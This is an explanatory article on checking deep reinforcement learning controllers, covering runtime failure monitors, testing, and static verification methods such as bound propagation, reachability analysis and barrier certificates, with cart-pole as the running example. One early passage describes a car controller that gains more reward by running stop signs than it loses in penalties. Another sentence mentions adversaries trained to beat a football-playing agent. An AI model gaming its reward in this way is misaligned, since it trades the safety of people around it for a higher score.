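# Failure monitoring for deep reinforcement learning systems, and how it differs from static safety verification

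## Reinforcement learning controllers and two ways to check them

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers over time. When a neural network makes the decisions, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Researchers have applied it to driving, robot arms and health care, where a bad decision can hurt somebody. Nobody can tell from reading such a network's weights what it will do.

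Engineers check reinforcement learning controllers in two main ways. Static verification proves mathematically, before deployment, that the controller will never do a specified dangerous thing. A runtime monitor is a separate program that tracks the controller while it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The difference is easiest to see on cart-pole, a toy problem that is also one of the field's standard benchmarks.

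### The cart and the pole

A controller has to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart along a short track. *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated problems, gives the rules. At every step the controller receives the *state*, which here is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It responds with an *action*, a push of fixed force to the left or right. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a *reward* of +1. One run from start to end is an *episode*. It begins with each of the four numbers set randomly between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches its time limit. The limit is 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one, which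 several of the safety studies below use.

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the trained network is the policy. The policy and the simulator form a closed loop because each push changes the state, and the policy uses the new state to choose the next push. This matters for safety because one poor push seldom does harm, but a slight bias to the right, repeated for 150 steps, can carry the cart off the track.

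Many cart-pole controllers are deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN takes the four numbers as input and outputs two others, one for "left" and one for "right", and the controller picks the action with the larger number. These outputs are *Q-values*. The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

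Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pole that never fell would have a Q-value of 100, and a Q-value of 20 corresponds to an episode that ends in about 22 steps. If the network has learned its Q-values well, they therefore give a rough forecast of failure. Controllers trained with other methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), have no Q-values to read, because these methods adjust the mapping from state to action directly. Such methods usually also train a separate estimate of how good each state is.

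### Why a high score is weak evidence of safety

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a DQN on cart-pole for 70,000 steps. It averaged 193 steps out of a possible 200, but in 1,000 test runs it drove the cart off the track 99 times.

The two figures are consistent because of how the reward is defined. Every step earns +1, including the step that takes the cart off the track, so a run that ends this way loses only the reward from the steps that would have followed. In the unsafe runs, the violation came at about step 146 on average, so these runs still collected almost three quarters of the maximum reward on average. Nine perfect runs and one such unsafe run average about 195.

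Subtracting a large penalty for accidents from the reward helps, but not always enough. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car rewarded for arriving early, which can gain more reward by running stop signs than it loses in penalties. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds more generally that safety is not simply another reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic and may not translate naturally into a smooth penalty.

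The main difficulty here is that failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand by reinforcement learning over 300,000 episodes. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If the designers had subtracted 1,000 points for each fall, the average return at that failure rate would have dropped by less than 0.01 points, which a training algorithm is unlikely to detect. The finished policy would also fall only about three times in another 300,000 episodes, so training would provide very little data from the states it most needs to learn about.

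Return can be a poor guide to how much anyone can prove about a policy's safety, even when the reward covers the safety property completely. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cart-pole by counting both a fallen pole and a cart off the track as violations, so that every violation also cut the reward short. None of the policies with near-maximal return passed verification for the full 200 steps, and for one of them the proof reached only step 27. These policies were decision trees trained with PPO, not neural networks. A "safe" verdict from the method is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be mistaken, so the result doesn't show that the policies fail often. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, in measured runs of the 500-step cart-pole, training methods with the same return had different rates of unsafe episodes.

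### Three things that "failure" can mean

So far a failure has meant breaking a *safety property*, a precise statement of what must never happen. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes safety as the requirement that a program never reaches a bad state, and says that what counts as bad depends on the task. Researchers also differ on what counts as bad. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat leaving the track as a violation, because it can damage the cart, but treat a fallen pole as normal behaviour. König and colleagues count both as violations.

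In robotics, "failure" more often means that the robot did not finish its task. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors on a robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time at folding cloth, 75 per cent at stacking plates and 50 per cent at picking up cubes. The robot's policy, π0.5, learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Failures such as a badly folded cloth endanger nobody, and they are common enough to give a monitor many examples to learn from. Good results on them may not carry over to a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes.

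The remaining meaning is a loss of performance when conditions change. Developers often train a policy in a simulator and deploy it where the dynamics differ from the simulator's or change over time. Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that the learned behaviour may then no longer be optimal or safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalization to settings unlike the training data as a well-known weakness of learned robot policies.

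If the pole in a cart-pole run topples at step 60 while the cart is near the centre, the controller has failed at its task. It has also violated safety under König and colleagues' definition, but not under Zolfagharian and colleagues' definition. If the pole instead stays upright but the cart creeps to the right and crosses the 2.4 mark at step 350, the run counts as an accident in the 500-step version, whereas the 200-step version would have ended it at step 200 with a perfect score.

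Loss of performance is harder to detect from a single run because it requires a comparison. If the pole in the step-60 run was heavier than the one used in training, the fall counts as a loss only if the policy would have done better with the original pole from the same start. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. It trains a second "challenger" agent on records of the first agent's behaviour, runs both from the same starting state, and flags each case in which the challenger earns more reward. Across five simulated problems, including cart-pole, it found an average of 2,518 such cases per problem. A flagged run may involve no accident, only a lower reward than was possible.

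### Every run, this run, or some runs

Static verification answers the question: does *any* run that the model allows break the safety property? The model consists of a set of starting states $S_0$ and a function $f$ that gives the next state, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$. König and colleagues write the property for a horizon of $n$ steps as

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}$$

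This means that from every permitted start, the state stays in the safe set at every step up to $n$. For cart-pole, $S_0$ is the four-dimensional box of values between −0.05 and 0.05. It contains infinitely many starting states, so a verifier has to check whole regions of states at once (the next section explains how). Verification may produce a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific run that breaks the property. Cautious methods like König and colleagues' may also produce neither.

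It is possible to prove properties of a learned policy that is a neural network, although some papers, such as *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), say it is not. Albarghouthi's textbook explains how to do it, either by translating the network into a system of constraints or by pushing an infinite set of inputs through it at once. The property must be one that can be stated mathematically, such as "the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre". Albarghouthi gives up on proving that a network is *correct* at a task such as recognizing cats, because nobody can write down mathematically what that task is.

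A runtime monitor addresses a narrower question, whether the current run is failing or about to fail. It comes from runtime verification, which *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes as a lightweight formal method that analyses a single execution and so complements exhaustive proof. The same work warns that the field has never agreed on how "runtime verification" differs from "runtime monitoring", and both terms are used in several senses. In the classical form, an engineer writes down a property and a program checks the observed run against it. On cart-pole, one line of code could compare the cart's position with 2.4, but this check would be nearly useless because the alarm would come as the cart left the track. Most monitors for learned policies therefore try to predict failure, which gives earlier warning but less certainty, since a prediction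 can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure.

Testing is a separate method that happens before deployment, like static verification, and examines individual runs, like a monitor. A tester chooses some starting states, runs the policy and records what happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A failure found in testing is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none proves little. If a policy fails with probability $\varepsilon$ per episode, the chance that $n$ independent episodes all go well is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and pushing that chance below 5 per cent takes roughly $3/\varepsilon$ episodes. Uesato and colleagues give a general lower bound of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes. In their example,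 a car's maker can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, so random testing would need at least 100 million miles of driving.

Testers can find failures much more efficiently than by choosing tests at random. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on earlier, less capable versions of the humanoid and used it to pick difficult starting positions. They found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The gain was smaller on cart-pole, where the 2022 study by Zolfagharian and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to create new test runs from old ones. It found an average of 2,367 unsafe episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same budget. But even if such a search finds no failures, some may still exist.

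### Measuring a monitor

Monitors make mistakes, so comparing them requires three measures. The *detection rate* is the share of failing runs on which the monitor raises an alarm before the run ends. The *false alarm rate* is the share of runs without failure on which it raises an alarm. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the failure.

Detection rates, false alarm rates and warning times can vary widely between tasks, as they did for SMARLA, the monitor that Zolfagharian and colleagues built for their DQN controllers. On cart-pole, with its most cautious alarm setting, it caught all 99 unsafe runs and raised 11 false alarms on the other 901, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. On average, about 104 steps remained when the alarm was raised. On a simulated highway, it caught 40 of 59 collisions, with a false alarm rate just under 5 per cent and an average lead time of three steps, occasionally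 only one. Whether three steps are enough to avoid a collision depends on how quickly the car can brake. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a monitor that misses a failure, one that notices it late, and one that notices it when recovery is no longer possible. A detection rate alone shows how many failures were missed, but not whether the others were noticed in time.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when failures are rare. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 94 per cent of the highway runs. A low false alarm rate can also mislead. On cart-pole, where one run in ten was unsafe, SMARLA had a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, and 99 of its 110 alarms were genuine. With a controller that fails once in 110,000 runs, a monitor with the same rate would raise more than 1,300 false alarms for each real failure, and the operators would presumably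 soon switch it off.

All of these rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises its alarm. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counted as half. Suppose three failing runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The failing run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor can reach 1 and still be useless, for example if its scores separate failing from successful runs only in the last step before the crash. The AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold.

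### What the checker can see

Finally, methods differ in how much of the controller they need to inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes the usual three levels of access. With *black-box* access, one can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the system's inner workings, such as the activations of individual neurons or the probabilities from which it samples its output. *White-box* access covers everything, including weights and gradients.

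Papers disagree on whether a method that reads Q-values is black-box. Zolfagharian and colleagues call SMARLA, which reads only Q-values, a black-box monitor because it needs neither the weights nor the training data. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat a football-playing agent and classed an attacker as white-box if it could read the agent's value estimate and action probabilities. For He and colleagues, a black-box tester can see only states, actions and rewards. *CORE-RL* (2026) is equally strict and describes a customer who sends states to a vendor's interface and gets back actions.

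Both readings are reasonable. Q-values are the output of DQN's network, but the controller outputs only "left" or "right" and discards the two numbers behind the choice. For anyone planning to use a monitor, the label matters less than whether the monitor can run on the available interface. The strict definition is more informative about this, since SMARLA could not run on the interface that *CORE-RL* describes. Static verification requires even more information, because the prover needs the network's weights and a model of the cart.

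## What static verification proves about a neural network controller

Given a network's weights and a model of the physical system, a verifier can try to prove an *open-loop* or a *closed-loop* property. An open-loop property involves only the network, and holds if the output stays in a given range for every input in a given set. A closed-loop property also involves the physical system, and holds if the system never becomes unsafe when it starts from any state in a given set.

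On cart-pole, an open-loop property might be that the controller pushes right whenever the pole leans more than five degrees to the right and is still falling that way. A verifier can check this without a model of the cart's motion, because the property concerns only a single pass through the network. But a controller that satisfies it could still let the cart drift off the track, so operators care mostly about closed-loop properties. Open-loop methods are still useful, because a closed-loop proof requires computing, at every step, which actions the network could output across a set of states.

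### Bounding a network's output

To check a whole region of states at once, verifiers use *bound propagation*, which pushes the region through the network layer by layer and keeps track of the range each neuron's output could take. Many controllers consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network of this kind has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and the output

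$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Its output $y$ is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises linearly to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and falls linearly back to 0 at $x = 1$. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.6, which is true.

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so $y$ lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove the property. It comes from pairing the first neuron's highest output with the second's lowest, although no single $x$ produces both.

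Better verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines, which preserve part of the link between neurons. If $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, the upper line for the first neuron is $0.5x + 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the lower line for the second neuron is $0.25(x - 0.5)$. Substituting both gives $y \le 0.5x + 0.5 - 0.5(x - 0.5) = 0.75$. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. Here the best choice is $\alpha = 0.25$, and its bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6.

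*Branch-and-bound* closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem into cases. If $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If $x \ge 0$, the first neuron passes $x$ through, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the bound becomes $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Both cases stay below 0.6, which completes the proof. On a real network, the verifier bounds each case and, if the bound is too loose, divides the set of inputs or the range of one neuron, repeating until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes this combination of bounding and dividing as the basis of the best open-loop verifiers, partly because graphics processors can bound many cases in parallel.

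### Why exact verification is hard

A neuron needs a case split only if its weighted sum can be positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. Such a neuron is called *unstable*. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly find an input that breaks the property or show that none exists. Verification is difficult because $n$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^n$ patterns.

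Deciding whether some input breaks a property of a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and every other problem with this feature can be translated into the verification problem. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that translates 3-SAT problems into verification problems to test verifiers on cases with known answers.

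The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron can represent each clause. For "a or b or not c", the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when the assignment satisfies every clause. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The tent function from the example above rules these out, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The network's second output is the sum of one tent function per variable, and the verifier must determine whether any input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A program that could always do this in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and no known algorithm does that.

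NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained controllers are often much easier to verify. In a 500-neuron controller for a simulated car, Akinwande and colleagues found only seven unstable neurons in a first pass over the run.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for solving linear constraints. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. This avoids checking most of the $2^n$ patterns.

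"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their designers trained them to reproduce a large table of precomputed scores, without using reinforcement learning. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score becomes the advice. One of the ten properties it checks is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds.

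### The scale of open-loop proofs

That competition, VNN-COMP, compares open-loop verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The networks ranged in size from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bounds and branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

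These problems are further from real deployment than their parameter counts suggest, because the sets of inputs are often tiny. In some VGGNet16 problems, only one pixel of one image can change. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers only inputs very close to one image, but a guarantee for a controller has to cover every state it might visit.

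The proofs are also only as reliable as the programs that produce them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The 2026 rules specify which software checks a counterexample, which makes verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

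### Following the system through time

A closed-loop proof must also account for the physical system. The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which computes the *reachable set*, all the states the system could occupy at a given time. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, no real run can reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of them.

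A system with a single state variable $x$ shows how this goes wrong. The next value of $x$ is $x + 0.5u$, where the controller is a one-neuron network, $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The system starts in [0.5, 1], and the safety property is that $x$ never falls below −0.2. Each step halves a positive $x$, so $x$ stays positive and the system is safe.

We now follow it with intervals, which become boxes in more than one dimension. At the start, $u$ lies between −1 and −0.5. The lowest next value combines the smallest $x$ with the strongest push, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, and the highest combines the largest $x$ with the weakest push, $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Neither combination can occur, because the controller pushes hardest when $x$ is largest. Repeating the calculation from [0, 0.75] gives [−0.375, 0.75], which extends below −0.2, so the proof fails.

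| Step | True set | One box | Two boxes, after splitting the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] |
| 1 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] | [0.125, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.625] |
| 2 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−0.375, 0.75] | [−0.125, 0.438] and [−0.063, 0.5] |

The last column shows the effect of *splitting*. If the verifier cuts the starting set in half and follows each half separately, both stay above −0.2 for two steps, but at the third step the lower end of the first box drops to about −0.34. Longer runs need more pieces, and the number of pieces multiplies with every state variable the verifier has to split.

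*Zonotopes* avoid the box method's error by preserving the dependence between $x$ and $u$. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The starting set becomes $x = 0.75 + 0.25e$. Because every $x$ in it is positive, the controller's output is exactly $u = -0.75 - 0.25e$, with the same unknown $e$. Adding half of $u$ to $x$ gives $0.375 + 0.125e$, which is the true set [0.25, 0.5], and the next step is exact too. Errors enter only when a neuron is unstable or the physics is nonlinear, and the verifier then adds a new unknown to cover the error.

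*Taylor models* handle nonlinear physics by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, the equations for cart-pole contain the sine of the pole's angle $\theta$. For angles up to 0.1 radians, $\theta - \theta^3/6$ matches the sine to within one ten-millionth, so the interval can be very narrow. It still widens from step to step, and over a long run it can become larger than the set of states being described.

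### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. Four tools took part in its 2026 neural network category, which had 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the shared unknowns. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the physics. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, combines linear bounds on the network with intervals or polytopes (many-sided shapes).

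In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the benchmarks, robot navigation and spacecraft docking. At least seven of the others use networks trained to imitate a conventional controller. The table gives the seconds each tool needed for a proof. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and a dash means the tool has no result.

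| Benchmark | Network | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring | 3 × 100 | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Simple car | 1 × 500 | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | undecided | – |
| Airplane | 100, 100, 20 | 12 | 2 s | disproved | disproved | disproved | – |
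| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, adversarial training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Cart-pole | – | 4 | 10 s | 227.2 (smaller start) | – | – | – |

Across all variants, CORA proved 14 properties, disproved 7 and left 2 undecided. CROWN-Reach also proved 14 and disproved 7, but left one undecided, a task labelled "Balancing" that is presumably cart-pole. JuliaReach proved 11, disproved 4 and left 2 undecided. The results for immrax cover six variants, with four proofs and two disproofs, although the accompanying text describes one of the disproofs, on attitude control, as a proof. The other disproof concerns a pendulum that the other three tools proved safe. The results differ because immrax models the controller as updating its action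 continuously, whereas the other tools model it as holding each action until the next control step.

The networks are tiny by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, according to Sasaki and colleagues. Progress has also been slow. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the list of proved, disproved and undecided cases hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

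Both navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task of driving a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The designers trained the first with standard reinforcement learning and the second with a form of adversarial training that adjusts the weights for a whole set of states around each training state, instead of for one state at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. The standard controller was also harder to verify with the other tools. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the other, and JuliaReach could not verify the standard controller. Designers who want a proof can therefore make verification much easier by planning for it during training.

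It remains undecided whether the docking controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, always keeps the spacecraft's speed below a limit that shrinks as it approaches its target. Simulated runs look fine, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error. In its worst corner, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so a verifier that overestimates the speed by 2 per cent can't complete the proof. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the worst starting speed to 0.198.

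Other tools also fell back on smaller starting sets, sometimes drastically smaller. The cart-pole property requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds after the start. CORA could prove this only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40 per cent, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach cut the range of six variables to 1 per cent each, leaving one part in a trillion. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second proof spans 500 decisions, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of the error added at each decision.

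VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend, shows how much a closed-loop result can depend on the pilot's response. The property to verify is that an aircraft that starts in a descent never comes dangerously close to an approaching aircraft over ten steps. The pilot may respond to each piece of advice with any of several accelerations. If the pilot always picks the middle one, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the worst one, they prove safety only for 19.5. The networks are identical in both cases, so no open-loop property could have revealed the difference.

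### CLIPPER and where the error comes from

Closed-loop verifiers have mostly used separate techniques for the network and the physics, and they lose information when passing results from one to the other. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the open-loop method to both. It first encloses each nonlinear term in the physics, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between two surfaces made of flat pieces. It then replaces these surfaces with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, whose slopes it can adjust like the $\alpha$ of a ReLU neuron. The physics and the network now have bounds of the same form, so CLIPPER can treat a run of 50 steps as one long network and trace linear bounds from the last state back to the first. As with zonotopes, this preserves the link between state and action.

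If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER branches by splitting the starting set, the range of a neuron or, unlike an open-loop verifier, the set of states at a step partway through the run. On two benchmarks, splitting partway through as well as at the start made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller with the same number of pieces, and took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

The evaluation of CLIPPER used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, with the physics converted from continuous time to discrete steps. Eight of the properties are true. CLIPPER proved six of them, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one. Two older verifiers, which translate the whole problem into constraints with yes-or-no variables, supported only four of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER was between 3.5 and about 1,000 times faster on those. Its advantage over CORA is less clear. CLIPPER took 0.5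 seconds on cruise control and CORA took 60, but on the standard navigation controller CLIPPER took 865 seconds and CORA took 265. CLIPPER also failed on docking and the quadrotor.

The conversion to discrete steps seems to have made some of the competing tools perform worse. In the continuous-time competition, CROWN-Reach proved the cruise-control property in three seconds and CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33, yet both tools are listed as failing on these properties in CLIPPER's comparison. The authors adapted the tools with some care and checked their settings against those each developer had used, but they warn that performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over. The ranking is therefore best read as applying only to discrete-time problems.

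CLIPPER never chose to split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. Its branching rule estimates how much each split would tighten the bound, and splitting states always scored higher. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from the physics. If so, better methods for analysing networks would help less with controllers this small than the attention they receive might suggest.

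A controller that reads images needs a far larger network. CLIPPER was also tested on one such controller, an emergency braking system that detects obstacles through a camera. No verifier has a formula for what a camera will show, so a second neural network generates the image from the distance to the obstacle, and any proof applies only to these generated images. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. The CLIPPER paper settles 1,116 of these, 1,105 of them with a short argument from mechanics that drag alone will stop the car in time, even if the controller never brakes. Analysing the network settled only the other 11.

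### Barrier certificates

All the closed-loop proofs above stop at a fixed time. CORA's cart-pole proof covers ten seconds and implies nothing about the eleventh. A *barrier certificate* removes the time limit. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions, written here for a system that moves in steps, with $f(s, \pi(s))$ as the state that follows $s$ under the policy $\pi$:

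1. $B(s) \le 0$ for every starting state $s$.
2. $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$.
3. If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(f(s, \pi(s))) \le 0$.

The first condition means the system starts in the region where $B$ is zero or negative. The third holds for every state in that region, so the system is still there after each step. The second means the region contains no unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. The verifier checks a single step from every state in the region instead of following the system through time, so no error builds up.

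For the one-variable system above, $B(x) = -x$ works. It is negative on the whole starting set [0.5, 1] and positive wherever $x$ is below −0.2. If $x$ is zero or more, the next value is half of $x$, so it is also zero or more. These three facts prove safety at every future step, whereas the single box failed after two steps.

The hard part on a real system is finding $B$. A common approach is to train a second neural network to serve as $B$ and check it with a verifier. The learner trains a candidate until it meets the three conditions at every sampled state. The verifier then searches the whole permitted region for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the candidate. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a certificate.

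Suppose the learner first proposes a certificate of the form $B(x) = c - x$ with $c = 0.4$, which would mean that $x$ stays at 0.4 or above. The verifier returns $x = 0.4$ as a counterexample, because the next value is 0.2 and $B$ rises from 0 to 0.2. The learner then lowers $c$ to −0.1. Positive values of $x$ now shrink towards zero without crossing it, and values between −0.1 and 0 stay where they are because the controller outputs nothing, so the verifier finds no further counterexample. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at −0.1, so bad training can't lead to a false certificate, though it can keep the learner from finding a true one. The loop may also run indefinitely, and failing to find a certificate doesn't mean that the system is unsafe.

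Checking the conditions is an open-loop problem if the policy, the physics and the certificate can be combined into one network. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve combines them for nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier has to prove that the certified region respects the safety constraints and that the system never leaves it, for every state in a bounded state space. The combined networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, compared with 138 million for the image classifier in the same competition.

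A related benchmark concerns Lyapunov functions, which resemble barrier certificates but prove that a system settles at a target. It replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier only has to handle ReLU neurons. This makes the problem easier to solve, but the proof then applies only to the approximation. Extending it to the quadrotor itself would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

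## Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions

A closed-loop proof covers only the physics in the verifier's model, and test results cover only the conditions tested. If the cart's motor weakens after deployment, neither still applies. One kind of runtime monitor therefore checks whether conditions still resemble those in training. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*, where "distribution" means the situations in the training data and how often each occurs.

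A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions learns only from normal runs and scores each step of a new run by how much it differs from them. It needs no examples of failure, which is a large practical advantage when failures are rare, as with the humanoid controller that fell once in 110,000 episodes. However, it assumes that unfamiliar conditions are dangerous and familiar ones are safe.

### Strange observations and strange transitions

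If a broken sensor reports that the cart is at position 40, a monitor can flag the reading from that value alone, because no normal run contains it. A weak motor is harder to detect. In a normal run, one push to the right raises the cart's velocity by about 0.2. With the motor at half strength, the velocity rises by about 0.1, but every position and velocity along the way could also occur in a normal run. Only the *transition*, the combination of state, action and next state, is abnormal. To detect it, the monitor has to compare the change in state with the normal effect of the action the policy chose.

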